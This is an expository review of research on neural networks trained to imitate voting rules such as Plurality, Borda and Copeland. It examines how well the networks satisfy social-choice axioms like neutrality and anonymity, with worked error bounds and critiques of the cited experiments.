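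The rules agree on most profiles, so the profiles where they disagree are more informative. The Condorcet winner and the Borda winner were different alternatives in 20 to 60 of every 1,000 test profiles. Burka and colleagues examined these profiles separately for networks trained on Condorcet winners. With three alternatives, the networks chose the Condorcet winner in 77% of these profiles with 7 voters, 51% with 9 and only 19% with 11, and otherwise chose the Borda winner. The 11-voter networks still agreed with Copeland, which always elects the Condorcet winner, on 91% of all test profiles.

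Burka and colleagues suggest that the structure of an MLP may suit the linear arithmetic of the Borda rule. Their encoding probably helps too. An alternative's Borda score on a ballot is the number of alternatives ranked below it, so with pairwise inputs the total score is a sum in which each term is an input or one minus an input. To count first places, a network must detect on each ballot whether an alternative wins all its comparisons, and five hidden units are very few to do that for eleven ballots.

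Which rule a network resembles also depends on the amount of training data. In *Voting*, the journal version of the work, Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2022) restrict the claim about Borda to networks trained on a limited, though reasonably large, sample. According to Hornischer and Terzopoulou, the 2022 article finds that a network trained on elections with a Condorcet winner resembles Borda up to about 1,000 training profiles and Copeland beyond that. The tendency towards Borda is therefore at least partly due to having too few examples, and it need not appear in networks trained on millions.

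The 2016 study also gives an early reason not to rely on a single training run. For each training sample, Burka and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random seeds, and counted an alternative as chosen if at least three of the five picked it. With Plurality labels, five alternatives and 11 voters, no alternative was picked by three or more networks on 27% of the profiles. The agreement rates in the table must exclude these profiles, because otherwise no rate in the last row could exceed 73%.

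### Networks that ignore the order of the ballots

*Learning to Elect* (Anil and Bao, 2021) used much larger networks, with about 10 million parameters each, and far more data. Its elections had 2 to 99 voters and 2 to 29 candidates. Three of its four designs treat a profile as a set of ballots, so the order of the voters cannot affect the result. DeepSets passes each ballot through the same small network, pools the outputs and feeds the result to a second network. The Set Transformer uses attention to let the representation of each ballot depend on all the others. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) treats the ballots as nodes of a fully connected graph. The fourth design, an ordinary MLP, was the comparison.

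The set-based networks trained on about 20 million elections. The MLP learned more slowly, so it trained on about 61 million. Anil and Bao removed elections with tied winners when training on these three rules. The table shows the share of test elections in which each network predicted the correct winner.

| Network | Plurality | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set Transformer | 100% | 99% | 82% |
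| GIN | 100% | 99% | 81% |
| DeepSets | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| MLP | 100% | 95% | 81% |

With this much data, the networks trained on Plurality learned to copy it, but Copeland remained difficult for every design. The set-based networks also remained accurate with more voters than they had trained on. In elections with 150 to 199 voters, their accuracy on Borda was 95% to 99%.

Anil and Bao then tested the trained networks on elections drawn at random from real preferences, using a sushi survey, Netflix film ratings and online workers' rankings of puzzles. Accuracy was at least 96% for all four designs and all three rules, including Copeland. They take this to mean that winners are harder to determine in their synthetic elections than in most real ones.

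Anil and Bao measured only accuracy for the copied rules. The three set-based designs are anonymous by construction and needed no test for it, but Anil and Bao did not measure how often the MLP violates anonymity. None of the designs guarantees neutrality, because each candidate has a fixed position in the input. Anil and Bao note that rearranging the input would make a set-based network neutral but no longer anonymous. They chose anonymity and did not measure neutrality. They warn against relying on such networks in real decisions before someone has analysed the networks' worst-case behaviour.

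### Thirty-six copies

Hornischer and Terzopoulou's first experiment, published in August 2025, tests networks trained to copy voting rules on five axioms: anonymity, neutrality, the Condorcet and Pareto principles, and independence. They trained three kinds of network on Plurality, Borda and Copeland, using four ways of generating profiles, for a total of 36 combinations.

The first kind is an MLP that takes all the ballots laid end to end. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe it as having four hidden layers of 128 units. (The parameter count they publish, 500,487, is that of a network with two such layers. This probably matters little, since in a side test the two sizes reached very similar accuracy.)

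The second is a convolutional network, a design from image recognition that slides small filters across a grid. The grid has a column for each voter and a row for each place on the ballot. One filter covers five consecutive places on a single ballot, and the next covers the same place on five neighbouring ballots. Reordering the voters changes which ballots are neighbours, so this design does not guarantee anonymity.

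The third kind of network borrows a method from language processing, treating each ranking as a word and a profile as a sentence. An algorithm called Word2vec first assigns every ranking a vector of 200 numbers, based on which rankings occur together in sample profiles. The network then averages the vectors of all the ballots, which makes it anonymous by construction, and passes the average through three ordinary layers. The design does not guarantee neutrality, because each of the 5,913 possible rankings of up to seven alternatives has its own vector, and no constraint relates the vector for "A, B, C" to the one for "B, A, C".

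The four ways of generating profiles are impartial culture, the urn model, the Mallows model and the Euclidean model. All but impartial culture produce voters whose views are related. In the Mallows model, each ballot is a random distortion of a shared reference ranking. In the Euclidean model, voters and alternatives are random points on a plane, and each voter ranks the alternatives from nearest to farthest.

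Each network trained for 15,000 steps on batches of 200 freshly generated profiles, for a total of 3 million profiles. This is 300 times as many as in the largest training set in Burka and colleagues' main experiment. Elections had up to 77 voters and 7 alternatives. The tests used 400 profiles per axiom, with 50 random reorderings of the voters per profile for anonymity and 50 random renamings of the alternatives per profile for neutrality.

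Hornischer and Terzopoulou report every result as a difference from the copied rule:

error = (rule's score) − (network's score)

A rule has 100% accuracy against its own labels, so a network with 95% accuracy has an error of 5 points. The error can be negative for an axiom that the rule itself sometimes violates. If a rule satisfies independence on 30% of profiles and the network trained to copy it does so on 35%, the error is −5 points.

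### Large losses of neutrality and anonymity

All three designs were most accurate on Plurality and less accurate on Copeland. Neutrality fell much further below 100% than accuracy did, for every rule, design and distribution. Hornischer and Terzopoulou single out the example of the word-embedding network trained on Plurality under impartial culture. It returned exactly the right winning set on 95.4% of profiles, but on 19.5% of profiles at least one renaming of the alternatives changed the outcome in a way that neutrality forbids.

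With 400 profiles, sampling error puts the neutrality score between roughly 77% and 84%. Two features of the test inflate the score. First, seven alternatives can be renamed in 5,040 ways, and the test tries only 50, so it can miss violations. Second, profiles have between one and seven alternatives, and those with only one cannot fail. If each number is equally likely, a seventh of the profiles have one alternative, and the failure rate among the others is about 23%.

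The gap between the two losses is partly because a profile passes the neutrality test only if the network's outputs on all 50 renamed copies are consistent, whereas accuracy depends on one output. This makes the result less surprising, but the network still violates neutrality, which Plurality never does.

The MLP and the convolutional network also satisfied anonymity much less than the three rules they copied, which satisfy it, another axiom, on every profile. Their neutrality losses were usually larger than their anonymity losses, and the difference was smallest for networks trained on Plurality. Hornischer and Terzopoulou interpret this as a bias towards anonymity when the two axioms conflict.

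The evidence does not fully support that reading. Neutrality and anonymity conflict only for rules that must always return a single winner. These networks can return ties, as the rules they copy do, so they did not have to give up one axiom to satisfy the other. The two tests also differ in strength, because 50 random renamings cover every possibility when there are only two or three alternatives, while 50 reorderings of 77 voters cover almost none. Some of the difference between the neutrality and anonymity scores may therefore reflect how easily each test finds violations.

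Hornischer and Terzopoulou also tried to improve the convolutional network's results by placing similar ballots next to each other before the network processed them. This sorting did not reliably improve the results, and where it raised one score it lowered another. It also couldn't guarantee anonymity, because both versions of the procedure start from the first voter's ballot.

### Perfect scores on Pareto

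No network violated the Pareto principle on any profile tested under impartial culture, and the results for the other distributions were similar. This is consistent with the rules the networks were trained to copy, since Plurality, Borda and Copeland all satisfy the principle.

The Pareto axiom is also the easiest of the five for an imperfect copy to satisfy, because a dominated alternative is rarely close to winning. Suppose all n voters rank x above y. Under Plurality, y gets no first-place votes. Under Borda, y scores at least n points less than x, so with 50 voters a network would have to misjudge the gap between their scores by at least 50 points to put y level with x. Copeland leaves a smaller margin, but y still trails x by at least one pairwise victory, because x beats y and everything that y beats.

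The perfect scores are consistent with the difficulties Burka and colleagues had earlier with five alternatives, because their networks had to identify the dominated alternative. To pass Hornischer and Terzopoulou's test, a network only has to keep that alternative out of the winning set, which doesn't require distinguishing it from the other losers.

### Copies that score higher than the original

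For the other two axioms, some networks scored higher than the rule that supplied their labels. The table summarises the results under impartial culture.

| Network | Copied rule | Condorcet principle | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Plurality | higher than the rule | about the same |
| Convolutional | Plurality | lower | about the same |
| Word-embedding | Plurality | higher | about the same |
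| MLP | Borda | higher | about the same |
| Convolutional | Borda | no gain | higher |
| Word-embedding | Borda | no gain | about the same |
| All three | Copeland | slightly lower | higher |

Copeland satisfies the Condorcet principle on every profile, so networks trained to copy it could not do better than the rule, and they did only slightly worse. Plurality often violates the principle, so a network trained to copy it can satisfy the principle more often than the rule does. In one comparison, Plurality satisfied it on 73.25% of profiles and the network on 79.75%. If the two scores come from separate samples of 400 profiles, the gap is a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive at best in an experiment with so many comparisons.

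A network can score higher on the Condorcet principle by getting ties wrong. Suppose two voters rank A, B, C, two rank B, A, C, and one ranks C, A, B. A and B have two first places each, so the Plurality label is {A, B}. But A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, so the Condorcet principle requires A to win alone. A network that returns {A} therefore satisfies the principle even though it doesn't match its label. Ties are common under Plurality, so this could account for some of the gain. A slight remaining tendency towards Borda, which elects Condorcet winners more often than Plurality does, would have the same effect.

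The gains on independence are harder to interpret. Hornischer and Terzopoulou acknowledge that the test for this axiom has high variance, because it samples from a huge number of possible comparison profiles. Whatever the cause, a higher score than the original rule's is evidence that the network differs from the rule, so someone who wanted a faithful copy of Copeland should count a gain of five points on independence as a departure, just like a loss of five points.

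### Renamed copies as training data

If a network violates neutrality, an obvious remedy is to train it on examples that demonstrate neutrality. A standard machine learning technique for this is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. For instance, an image classifier can train on mirror images of its photographs, labelled the same way as the originals. Hornischer and Terzopoulou credit Lirong Xia with proposing the technique for voting in 2013 and know of nobody who tested it before their second experiment.

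If a rule is neutral and anonymous, a profile's winner determines the winner of every copy made by renaming the alternatives or reordering the ballots, so the rule doesn't have to be run again. In the 21-voter profile where Borda elects B, swapping the names A and B on every ballot makes A the winner, and shuffling the ballots leaves B the winner. A profile with five alternatives has 119 renamed versions besides the original, and one with dozens of voters has too many reorderings to use them all.

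The experiment tests whether training on such copies improves neutrality or anonymity without hurting accuracy, and whether it does so better than training on the same number of new profiles. The second comparison is needed because almost any further training might improve a half-trained network, so improvement alone would not show that the copies teach the axiom.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou used two designs, both with at most 55 voters and 5 alternatives. In the first, they trained a network on an initial set of sampled profiles and then duplicated it. One duplicate continued training on renamed or reordered versions of the initial profiles, and the other on equally many newly sampled profiles. For the convolutional network and the word-embedding network, the duplicate trained on renamed copies almost always had lower neutrality than the one trained on new profiles. For the MLP, the results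 were mixed. Accuracy was generally about the same either way, although the copies sometimes lowered it. After 500 initial steps and 1,000 more on renamed copies, the convolutional network was up to 10 points less accurate than the duplicate trained on new profiles.

In this design, the first duplicate is trained on no new elections after the initial phase, so it may lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to the axiom. The second design avoids this by including new profiles in every batch. They make up a share p of the batch, and the rest are altered copies of them. With p = 10% and a batch of 200, each step uses 20 new profiles and 180 copies, nine for each new profile. The 5,000 training steps of this experiment then require 100,000 sampled elections instead of a million.

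Accuracy and neutrality were both poor below p = 10%. From 10% upwards, accuracy varied by no more than 5 points. Neutrality was equally stable for the convolutional network on all three rules and, from about p = 25%, for the MLP on Borda. In the remaining cases, neutrality was highest at p = 100%, where there were no copies. There were only two exceptions to this pattern, both small and both for the convolutional network.

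So copies can replace most of the sampled data with little loss of accuracy, but they don't reliably raise neutrality above what fresh samples achieve. The same held for anonymity, which Hornischer and Terzopoulou could test only on the MLP and the convolutional network. In their abstract, they write that training with axiom-specific data "does not enhance alignment with those axioms." In the body of the article, they make the weaker claim that additional copies can increase axiom satisfaction, though no more than equally many new profiles would.

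The difference matters when new profiles are unavailable. A simulation can generate unlimited labelled elections, so comparing renamed copies with fresh samples is fair there. Someone with records of only a few hundred real elections can't generate fresh samples, so renamed copies may be their best way to improve both accuracy and neutrality. Hornischer and Terzopoulou suggest adding such copies to small sets of real elections, but only to raise accuracy.

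Renamed or reordered copies add so little under impartial culture because every profile is equally likely, including all the renamed and reordered versions of any given one. Random sampling therefore already treats the names of alternatives and the positions of voters evenly. A renamed copy gives the network a label for a profile closely related to one it has trained on, whereas a new sample gives it a label for an unrelated one. In both cases, training scores each output against its own label and does not compare the network's outputs on a profile and its copy.

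Renaming has a clearer use when the data favour particular names. Caiata and colleagues, who train networks to elect committees, rename the alternatives at random in every profile. In one of their distributions, every voter has the same ranking, with alternative 1 first, alternative 2 second and so on. Without renaming, a network trained on it could get every label right by always electing the lowest-numbered alternatives. Renaming removes that shortcut, but Caiata and colleagues did not test whether their trained networks are neutral.

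The second experiment could also have missed a small benefit. If each neutrality score comes from 400 profiles, the difference between two scores near 80% has a standard error of almost 3 points. A real improvement of 3 or 4 points could therefore easily go undetected in a single comparison, though a large one would have shown up. The convolutional and word-embedding networks also scored consistently lower in the first design, which is evidence against an undetected benefit for those two.

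### Limits and later work

Hornischer and Terzopoulou's networks are small. The largest has 1.8 million parameters, and all the experiments ran on a laptop without a graphics processor. Size alone may not be the problem, since an MLP with six hidden layers was no more accurate than the standard one in a side test. But nobody has measured how the axiom scores change with networks the size of Anil and Bao's, or with much larger ones.

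A bigger gap is that the main results rely on one random seed. Hornischer and Terzopoulou did repeat the training ten times for networks that copy Plurality, holding out a different tenth of a fixed set of 100,000 profiles each time. Average accuracy was 95.0% for the MLP, 97.0% for the convolutional network and 98.8% for the word-embedding network. They describe the variation as small, which is true of accuracy, but the worst word-embedding network made about forty times as many errors as the best, misclassifying 4.2% of its test profiles compared with 0.1%. They recorded no axiom scores for the repeated runs. The neutrality loss of 19.5 points therefore comes from one trained network, although a single unlucky seed could hardly explain the large neutrality losses across all 36 combinations.

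All the profiles were synthetic. Anil and Bao's networks were more accurate on real preferences than on random ones, so neutrality and anonymity might also hold more often on real preferences, but neither study measured this. Hornischer and Terzopoulou also did not test monotonicity, which they list as future work. A network could therefore satisfy their five axioms in every test and still make a winning candidate lose when a voter ranks that candidate higher.

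No other group appears to have repeated the axiom measurements. The test profiles came from the same distribution as the training profiles, which makes the low axiom scores more worrying than if they had arisen under distribution shift, that is, on profiles unlike the training data. The 2026 review by An and Du endorses the main finding but wrongly describes the low scores as arising under such a shift.

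The closest thing to a follow-up is by Li and colleagues, who trained their graph network, anonymous and neutral by construction, to copy the same three rules. They trained it on elections with 3 to 50 voters and 2 to 10 candidates. On elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates, its average accuracy over ten training runs was 92% for Plurality, 100% for Borda and 78% for Copeland. A version with a tenth of the parameters did about as well.

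Li and colleagues also trained DeepSets networks, which are anonymous but not neutral, and tested them on elections with 75 voters and 10 candidates. The best of these reached 83% on Plurality, 46% on Borda and 45% on Copeland. Li and colleagues conjecture that the graph network does better because its built-in neutrality means it doesn't have to use capacity to learn that candidates' names are irrelevant. That is plausible, but the two designs also differ in other ways. The DeepSets results of Li and colleagues are also far below the 96% on Borda and 83% on Copeland that Anil and Bao obtained with larger DeepSets networks, so a better-trained DeepSets network might have narrowed the gap.

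Li and colleagues report accuracy for the copied rules but no axiom scores. Scores for anonymity and neutrality would add little, since their network can violate these axioms only when it breaks exact ties. Yet it disagrees with Copeland in more than a fifth of the test elections. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's word-embedding network showed the opposite pattern, with high accuracy but frequent violations of neutrality.

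## Why an accurate network can still break the axioms

Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained networks to copy voting rules, and the networks fell much further short on neutrality than on accuracy. This is partly because a neutrality check depends on many outputs, while an accuracy check depends on only one. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) treats each label as a constraint on the model, which puts both kinds of score on one scale. If labels are the only constraints, the violation rate is the error rate, but neutrality adds many more constraints per profile.

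### What accuracy guarantees

Suppose a network F copies a neutral rule G and errs on a share e of profiles. Take a random profile P and a random renaming σ. If F is right on both P and σ(P), then

F(σ(P)) = G(σ(P)) = σ(G(P)) = σ(F(P))

and neutrality holds for that pair. A violation therefore requires an error on P, on σ(P) or on both. If renaming leaves the distribution of profiles unchanged, each of these errors has probability e, so

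Pr(one random renaming exposes a violation) ≤ 2e

The word-embedding network trained on Plurality has an error rate e of 4.6%, so a single random renaming can expose a violation on at most 9.2% of profiles, regardless of what the network has learned.

With 50 renamings, there are 51 outputs that could be wrong, and the bound becomes 51e. At e = 4.6% this is 235%, which is uninformative. The bound is informative only when e is below 1/51, or about 2%, and guaranteeing 95% neutrality would require an error rate below 0.1%. Ron (2025), in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant*, gives the general form of this result for property testing. A tester whose q queries are each uniformly distributed will usually accept a function whose distance from having the property is at most on the order of 1/q, so a tester that makes more queries tolerates fewer errors.

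The guarantee is much stronger for single-profile axioms. Copeland satisfies the Condorcet principle on every profile, so whenever a network copying Copeland violates the principle, it also makes an error, and violations can't outnumber errors. This is probably why the copies of Copeland lost so little on the Condorcet principle and so much on neutrality. The satisfaction degree can still fall by more than e, because it leaves out the profiles without a Condorcet winner.

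A network can violate neutrality without making errors if the distribution doesn't meet this condition. For example, if every voter in every profile ranks A first, a network that always elects A is always correct, but it violates neutrality when there is a second alternative. The violation doesn't reduce its accuracy because the profiles with renamed alternatives fall outside the distribution. Impartial culture meets the condition. The Mallows model, which concentrates ballots around a reference ranking, meets it only if the reference ranking is itself drawn at random.

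The bound also gives a minimum error rate from a measured violation rate, without any labels. If single renamings expose violations on 6% of profiles, the network must be wrong on at least 3% of profiles. Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, prove a similar result for models that predict one column of a table from the others. They compute a model's distribution for a wine's quality rating directly, without the wine's colour, and again by averaging its predictions for red and for white, weighted by the model's own probabilities for each colour. The two results would be equal for any true distribution, so the gap between them puts a lower bound on the model's error. Every model they tested had such gaps on every dataset.

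### The same accuracy with different neutrality scores

Renaming the alternatives in a five-alternative profile gives a family of 120 profiles, including the original. Three networks can each get one profile in 120 wrong, for an accuracy of 99.2%, and differ only in which profiles they get wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Profiles failing on one random renaming | On 50 | On all 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
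| One profile in every family | 1.7% | 35% | 100% |
| Every profile in one family out of 120, with inconsistent answers | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Every profile in one family out of 120, with the same mistake each time | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So a network with 99.2% accuracy can have any neutrality score from 0% to 100% if the test is exhaustive. The top row comes close to the bound of 2e for one renaming, so nobody can tighten that bound much without knowing how the errors are arranged.

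Ron gives a simpler example of the same effect, a test of whether a list is in increasing order. The tester picks an entry and looks for its value by binary search, which starts in the middle and moves left if the value there is too large or right if it is too small. In the list 1, 2, 3, 8, 4, 5, 6, 7, a search for 4, 5, 6 or 7 starts at the 8, moves left and fails. Half the entries therefore fail the test, although changing only the 8 would put the list in order.

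### Errors cluster on some profiles

Hornischer and Terzopoulou's network must lie somewhere between these extremes. If each renamed copy independently had a 4.6% chance of being wrong, the network would get all 51 different profiles right with probability 0.954^51, or about 9%. But its measured neutrality score was 80.5%.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because many test profiles have fewer than 51 versions. The number of alternatives was drawn at random from one to seven, and a profile with two alternatives has only two versions, however many renamings the tester draws. The table repeats the calculation for each number of alternatives, on the assumption that the network never errs with one alternative and errs equally often with any other number. The error rate for two or more alternatives is then 5.4%.

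| Alternatives | Versions of each profile | Average number of versions tested | Predicted neutrality if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 72% |
| 4 | 24 | 21 | 31% |
| 5 | 120 | 42 | 10% |
| 6 | 720 | 49 | 7% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 51 | 6% |

The average is 45%. This is five times the naive estimate but still far below 80.5%, and sampling error can't account for the difference.

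The assumption of equal error rates is surely wrong, since more alternatives make the task harder, but Hornischer and Terzopoulou don't publish error rates by number of alternatives. They do report an average accuracy of 98.8% for word-embedding networks trained on Plurality elections with at most five alternatives. If the larger network also erred on only 1.2% of those elections, it must have erred on about 13% of elections with six or seven alternatives to reach 4.6% overall. If errors were independent, the neutrality score would then be 59%. Getting to 80.5% by shifting errors towards larger numbers of alternatives would require an error rate of around 31% with seven alternatives and below 1% with six, which is hard to believe of a network that is counting first places.

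So the errors almost certainly cluster. Some profiles attract errors on many of their renamed copies, and most attract few or none.

If all the errors fell in families of profiles that fail the test, the average error rate in those families would be 4.6/19.5, or 24%. Errors elsewhere would lower this figure, so the network gets at least three quarters of the versions of a failing profile right on average, give or take some sampling error. It therefore can't just be breaking ties by name and making no other errors. A network that elected only the alphabetically first of two tied alternatives would be wrong on every version of a tied profile. The share of failing profiles would then be no higher than the error rate, but it is about four times as high.

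### Are the failing profiles near-ties?

Close elections are a plausible cause of the violations. Under Plurality, a 20–20 split has two winners and a 21–20 split has one, so the network's output has to depend on a single vote among 41. Replacing one ballot out of 41 moves the word-embedding network's averaged vector by only a forty-first of the difference between the two ballots' vectors. Because the network learns each ranking's vector separately, its estimate of an alternative's support probably varies a little with the alternative's name. An error of half a vote wouldn't change the result of a landslide, but in a near-tie it could produce the wrong winning set under some names and the right one under others, which is the pattern just calculated.

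Near-ties are common. With two alternatives under impartial culture, 40 voters split evenly 12.5% of the time, and 41 voters produce a one-vote margin 24.5% of the time. Close races for first place are even more frequent with more alternatives.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Anil and Bao's networks copied Plurality almost perfectly after training only on elections without ties, though they were also larger and had more training data. Hornischer and Terzopoulou give two small elections in which a network scores two candidates almost equally. In one, with eight voters, the network gives A 0.51 and B 0.49 and so elects only A, while Borda and Copeland elect B. In the other, with four voters, a network gives B 0.51 and C 0.49 and so elects only B, while Plurality, Borda and Copeland all declare a tie between B and C. These networks were trained on axioms rather than on a rule's winners,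 and Hornischer and Terzopoulou chose the examples for having few voters, so the examples can't show how often near-ties cause violations.

No published study appears to have checked whether neutrality violations are concentrated in near-ties. Doing so would be easy: sort the test profiles by the winner's margin and compute a neutrality score for each group. A score in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) suggests a useful addition. It is meant for decisions on which several comparable models may disagree, and has the form

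c(x) = | f̄(x) − 1/2 | − average of | f_k(x) − f_k(v_j) |

where f_k(x) is model k's output on input x, f̄(x) is the average over the models, and the v_j are slightly altered versions of x. The first term is large when the decision is clear, and the second when small changes to the input move the output a lot. For neutrality, one could use a single network and let the v_j be renamed copies, following the same alternative under its new names.

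However, the two terms would have to stay separate, because a near-tie can have the same score as a confident decision that depends heavily on names. For example, an output of 0.52 that moves by 0.05 on average scores −0.03, as does an output of 0.90 that moves by 0.43.

### Networks that satisfy axioms and are wrong

High axiom scores guarantee even less about accuracy than accuracy does about axioms. A network that always elects A is anonymous. One that always declares a tie among all the alternatives is both anonymous and neutral, but it is right only when the rule it is meant to copy declares the same tie.

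A network that elects the alternative with the lowest Borda score would score 100% on anonymity and neutrality, but its accuracy against Borda labels would be close to zero. In the 21-voter profile, where Borda elects B, it would elect D, which every voter ranks below B. It satisfies anonymity because reordering the ballots doesn't change the scores, and neutrality because renaming the alternatives renames the lowest-scoring one in the same way.

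A network can satisfy both axioms without any training. Li and colleagues' proof for their graph network relies only on permutation equivariance, which means that reordering the graph's nodes reorders the outputs in the same way, so the proof also holds for random weights.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, characterise the errors that such tests miss. They study models that read charts, editing a chart's data so that the right answer changes in a known way and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The check misses a systematic error exactly when the error commutes with the edit, meaning that making the error and transforming the answer give the same result in either order. For the Borda loser, we can treat the whole Borda ranking as the answer and turning it upside down as the error. Renaming and inverting a ranking give the same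 result in either order, so no renaming can expose the error.

Other errors show up under some renamings but not others. Suppose a network reports B whenever A should win, and A whenever B should. Swapping the names A and B doesn't reveal this, but swapping A and C does. When B should win, the network elects A both before and after that swap, although neutrality requires its winner to change from A to C. With three or more alternatives, a tester who tries every renaming will catch any fixed mix-up of names. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that a single swap misses 2(m − 2)! of the m! ways to permute m labels, while a cyclic renaming, which moves every label one place along, misses only m. With six labels, the swap misses 48 of the 720 permutations and the cyclic renaming misses 6.

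Khanbayov and Kurban also compared the two edits on 150 charts with six categories. The swap flagged 5.3% of the charts and the cyclic renaming flagged 44.0%. They present this eightfold difference as a match for the ratio of 48 to 6, but those are the numbers of possible mix-ups that each edit misses. If all mix-ups were equally likely, the swap would catch 93% of them and the cyclic renaming 99%, so the match looks like a coincidence. The experiment still supports the advice to use cyclic renamings.

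Consistent errors are common in practice. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested two language models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial exam questions and calculation problems, along with variants that reordered the options, reworded the question or changed it in other ways. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for consistency across the variants. Consistent answers had a lower error rate than the rest (6% compared with 34%), but they accounted for most of the errors because almost nine in ten answers were consistent.

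Zhang and colleagues also found that the two models tended to get the same items wrong. Both were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 items they had in common, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent.

### Two readings of the gap

In a footnote, Hornischer and Terzopoulou give two interpretations of the neutrality results. The first is that a network this accurate should have learned the idea of the rule, including its indifference to names, so the number of violations is surprisingly bad. The second is that being right on a profile and 50 renamed copies is harder than being right on one profile, so the results are unsurprising or even good. They don't choose between the two there, but their conclusion that such networks "do not learn to vote with principles" fits the first better.

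The optimistic reading better explains the size of the gap between the 4.6% error rate and the 19.5% failure rate. Ordinary errors are enough to produce a gap that large when the test has 50 chances to find one, and independent errors would have produced a much higher failure rate. Repeating the test with fewer renamings would not show which reading is right. With one renaming, the failure rate must be below 9.2% on either reading, because the 2e bound holds for any network.

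The pessimistic reading is right that any violation of neutrality proves that names affect the network's output. A network that ignored names might still pick the wrong winner, but it would repeat each mistake under every renaming, so it would be less accurate but still neutral. The test checks only whether answers are consistent, not whether they are correct, as the network that elects Borda losers shows. It remains unclear whether the network mostly counts first places, with names adding a little noise, or has learned a separate and uneven set of patterns for each name.

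If the alternatives' names only add noise, violations should occur only in near-ties, and the names that produce errors should vary from profile to profile. If the network has learned each name separately, some violations should occur at wide margins, and the errors should follow particular names. For instance, the network might classify a win for A correctly more often than the same win for E. With five alternatives, a tester could run all 120 renamings of each profile, restore the original names in the outputs, and tabulate the errors by margin and by the name the correct winner had in the input. This would distinguish the two possibilities better than any neutrality score.

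A stricter test would withhold some names from part of the training. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, ran a similar test with images of handwritten digits, each rotated to eight angles. The training data included nine of the digits at every angle and the tenth at every angle except upright. Three kinds of network were accurate on ordinary test images but much less accurate on the omitted upright ones. Using more angles improved accuracy on the omitted images, but training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't.

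Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of very wide networks, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. These networks extend a symmetry to unfamiliar cases only when the classes are far apart and the transformed versions of each input are close together. They conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't already built into their design.

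Renamed profiles are not close together in the encoding that Hornischer and Terzopoulou's MLP uses. Swapping two names on all 77 ballots changes 308 of its 3,773 inputs, whereas swapping two alternatives on a single ballot changes four. The theory therefore gives some support to the pessimistic reading, but only indirectly, because the voting networks trained on all names equally and had no missing cases to fill in. The equivalent experiment would train the network on narrow wins for A, B, C and D but only landslides for E, and then test it on narrow wins for E. A network that had learned to disregard names would do as well on these as on narrow wins for the other four.

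Perin and Deny also cite theoretical work finding that symmetry emerges in ensembles of networks trained on perfectly symmetric data. Impartial culture is symmetric in this sense. If the theory applies here, averaging the outputs of many networks trained from different random seeds should remove most neutrality violations, even if each network violates neutrality individually. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's single-seed results can't show whether it does.

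## Networks trained on the axioms instead of on examples

A label gives the winner of one election but does not constrain how a network treats a renamed copy of that election. In their third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou train a network without labels. The network picks winners for randomly generated profiles, and training penalises it according to how badly its outputs break the axioms. Since no existing rule supplies the answers, the network can learn a new voting rule.

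### Axioms as penalties

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, in whichever direction lowers a number called the loss. Whether an axiom holds on a profile is a yes-or-no matter, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the answer the same, so it gives training no direction. Hornischer and Terzopoulou therefore replace each axiom with a loss that varies smoothly and is zero when the axiom holds perfectly. Three of their losses use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

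KL(p, q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

For anonymity, they reorder the voters at random N times and average the divergence between the network's outputs f before and after:

L_A(P) = (1/N) Σ_r KL( f(P), f(π_r(P)) )

The Condorcet loss is zero if the profile has no Condorcet winner. If there is one, a, the loss compares the output with a target t_a that has a 1 for a and a 0 for every other alternative:

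L_C(P) = KL( f(P), t_a )

Read literally, this formula divides by the zeros in t_a. Training usually puts the target first, which gives −ln p_a, where p_a is the probability that the network assigns to a. The loss is then 0.69 when p_a is 0.5 and 0.01 when p_a is 0.99.

The Pareto loss adds up the values of dominated alternatives, over all pairs in which every voter ranks a above b:

L_P(P) = Σ sigmoid( f(P)_b )

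For independence, they pick pairs of alternatives at random and reshuffle every ballot without changing the order of the pair. If y and y′ are the outputs before and after,

L_I(P) = Σ_r KL( (y_a, y_b), (y′_a, y′_b) )

This is stricter than the axiom, which only forbids a loser to become a winner. The loss penalises any change in the two outputs.

A network could avoid most of these penalties by giving every alternative a value near 0. It would never elect a dominated alternative, and its winning set, always empty, would never change. A further loss rules this out by penalising the network whenever its highest value p_j is below the threshold for winning:

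L_NW(P) = max( 0.5 − max_j p_j, 0 )

If the highest value is 0.3, the penalty is 0.2. Hornischer and Terzopoulou say they always need this term because otherwise the network may never name a winner.

A low loss does not guarantee a high satisfaction degree. Suppose reordering the voters moves an alternative's probability of winning from 0.51 to 0.49. The winning set changes, which violates anonymity, but the divergence is only 0.0008. A move from 0.99 to 0.60 changes no winner and has a divergence of 0.46, more than 500 times as large. Training can therefore mostly reduce differences that don't change the winners, while leaving violations at near-ties uncorrected.

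### Guaranteeing anonymity and neutrality

The alternative to penalising violations is to make them impossible. The word-embedding network does this for anonymity by averaging the ballots' vectors. Neutrality can be added after training. For a profile with m alternatives, one runs the network on every renamed copy, restores the original names in the outputs, and averages the logits:

f̄(P) = (1/m!) Σ_σ σ⁻¹( f(σ(P)) )

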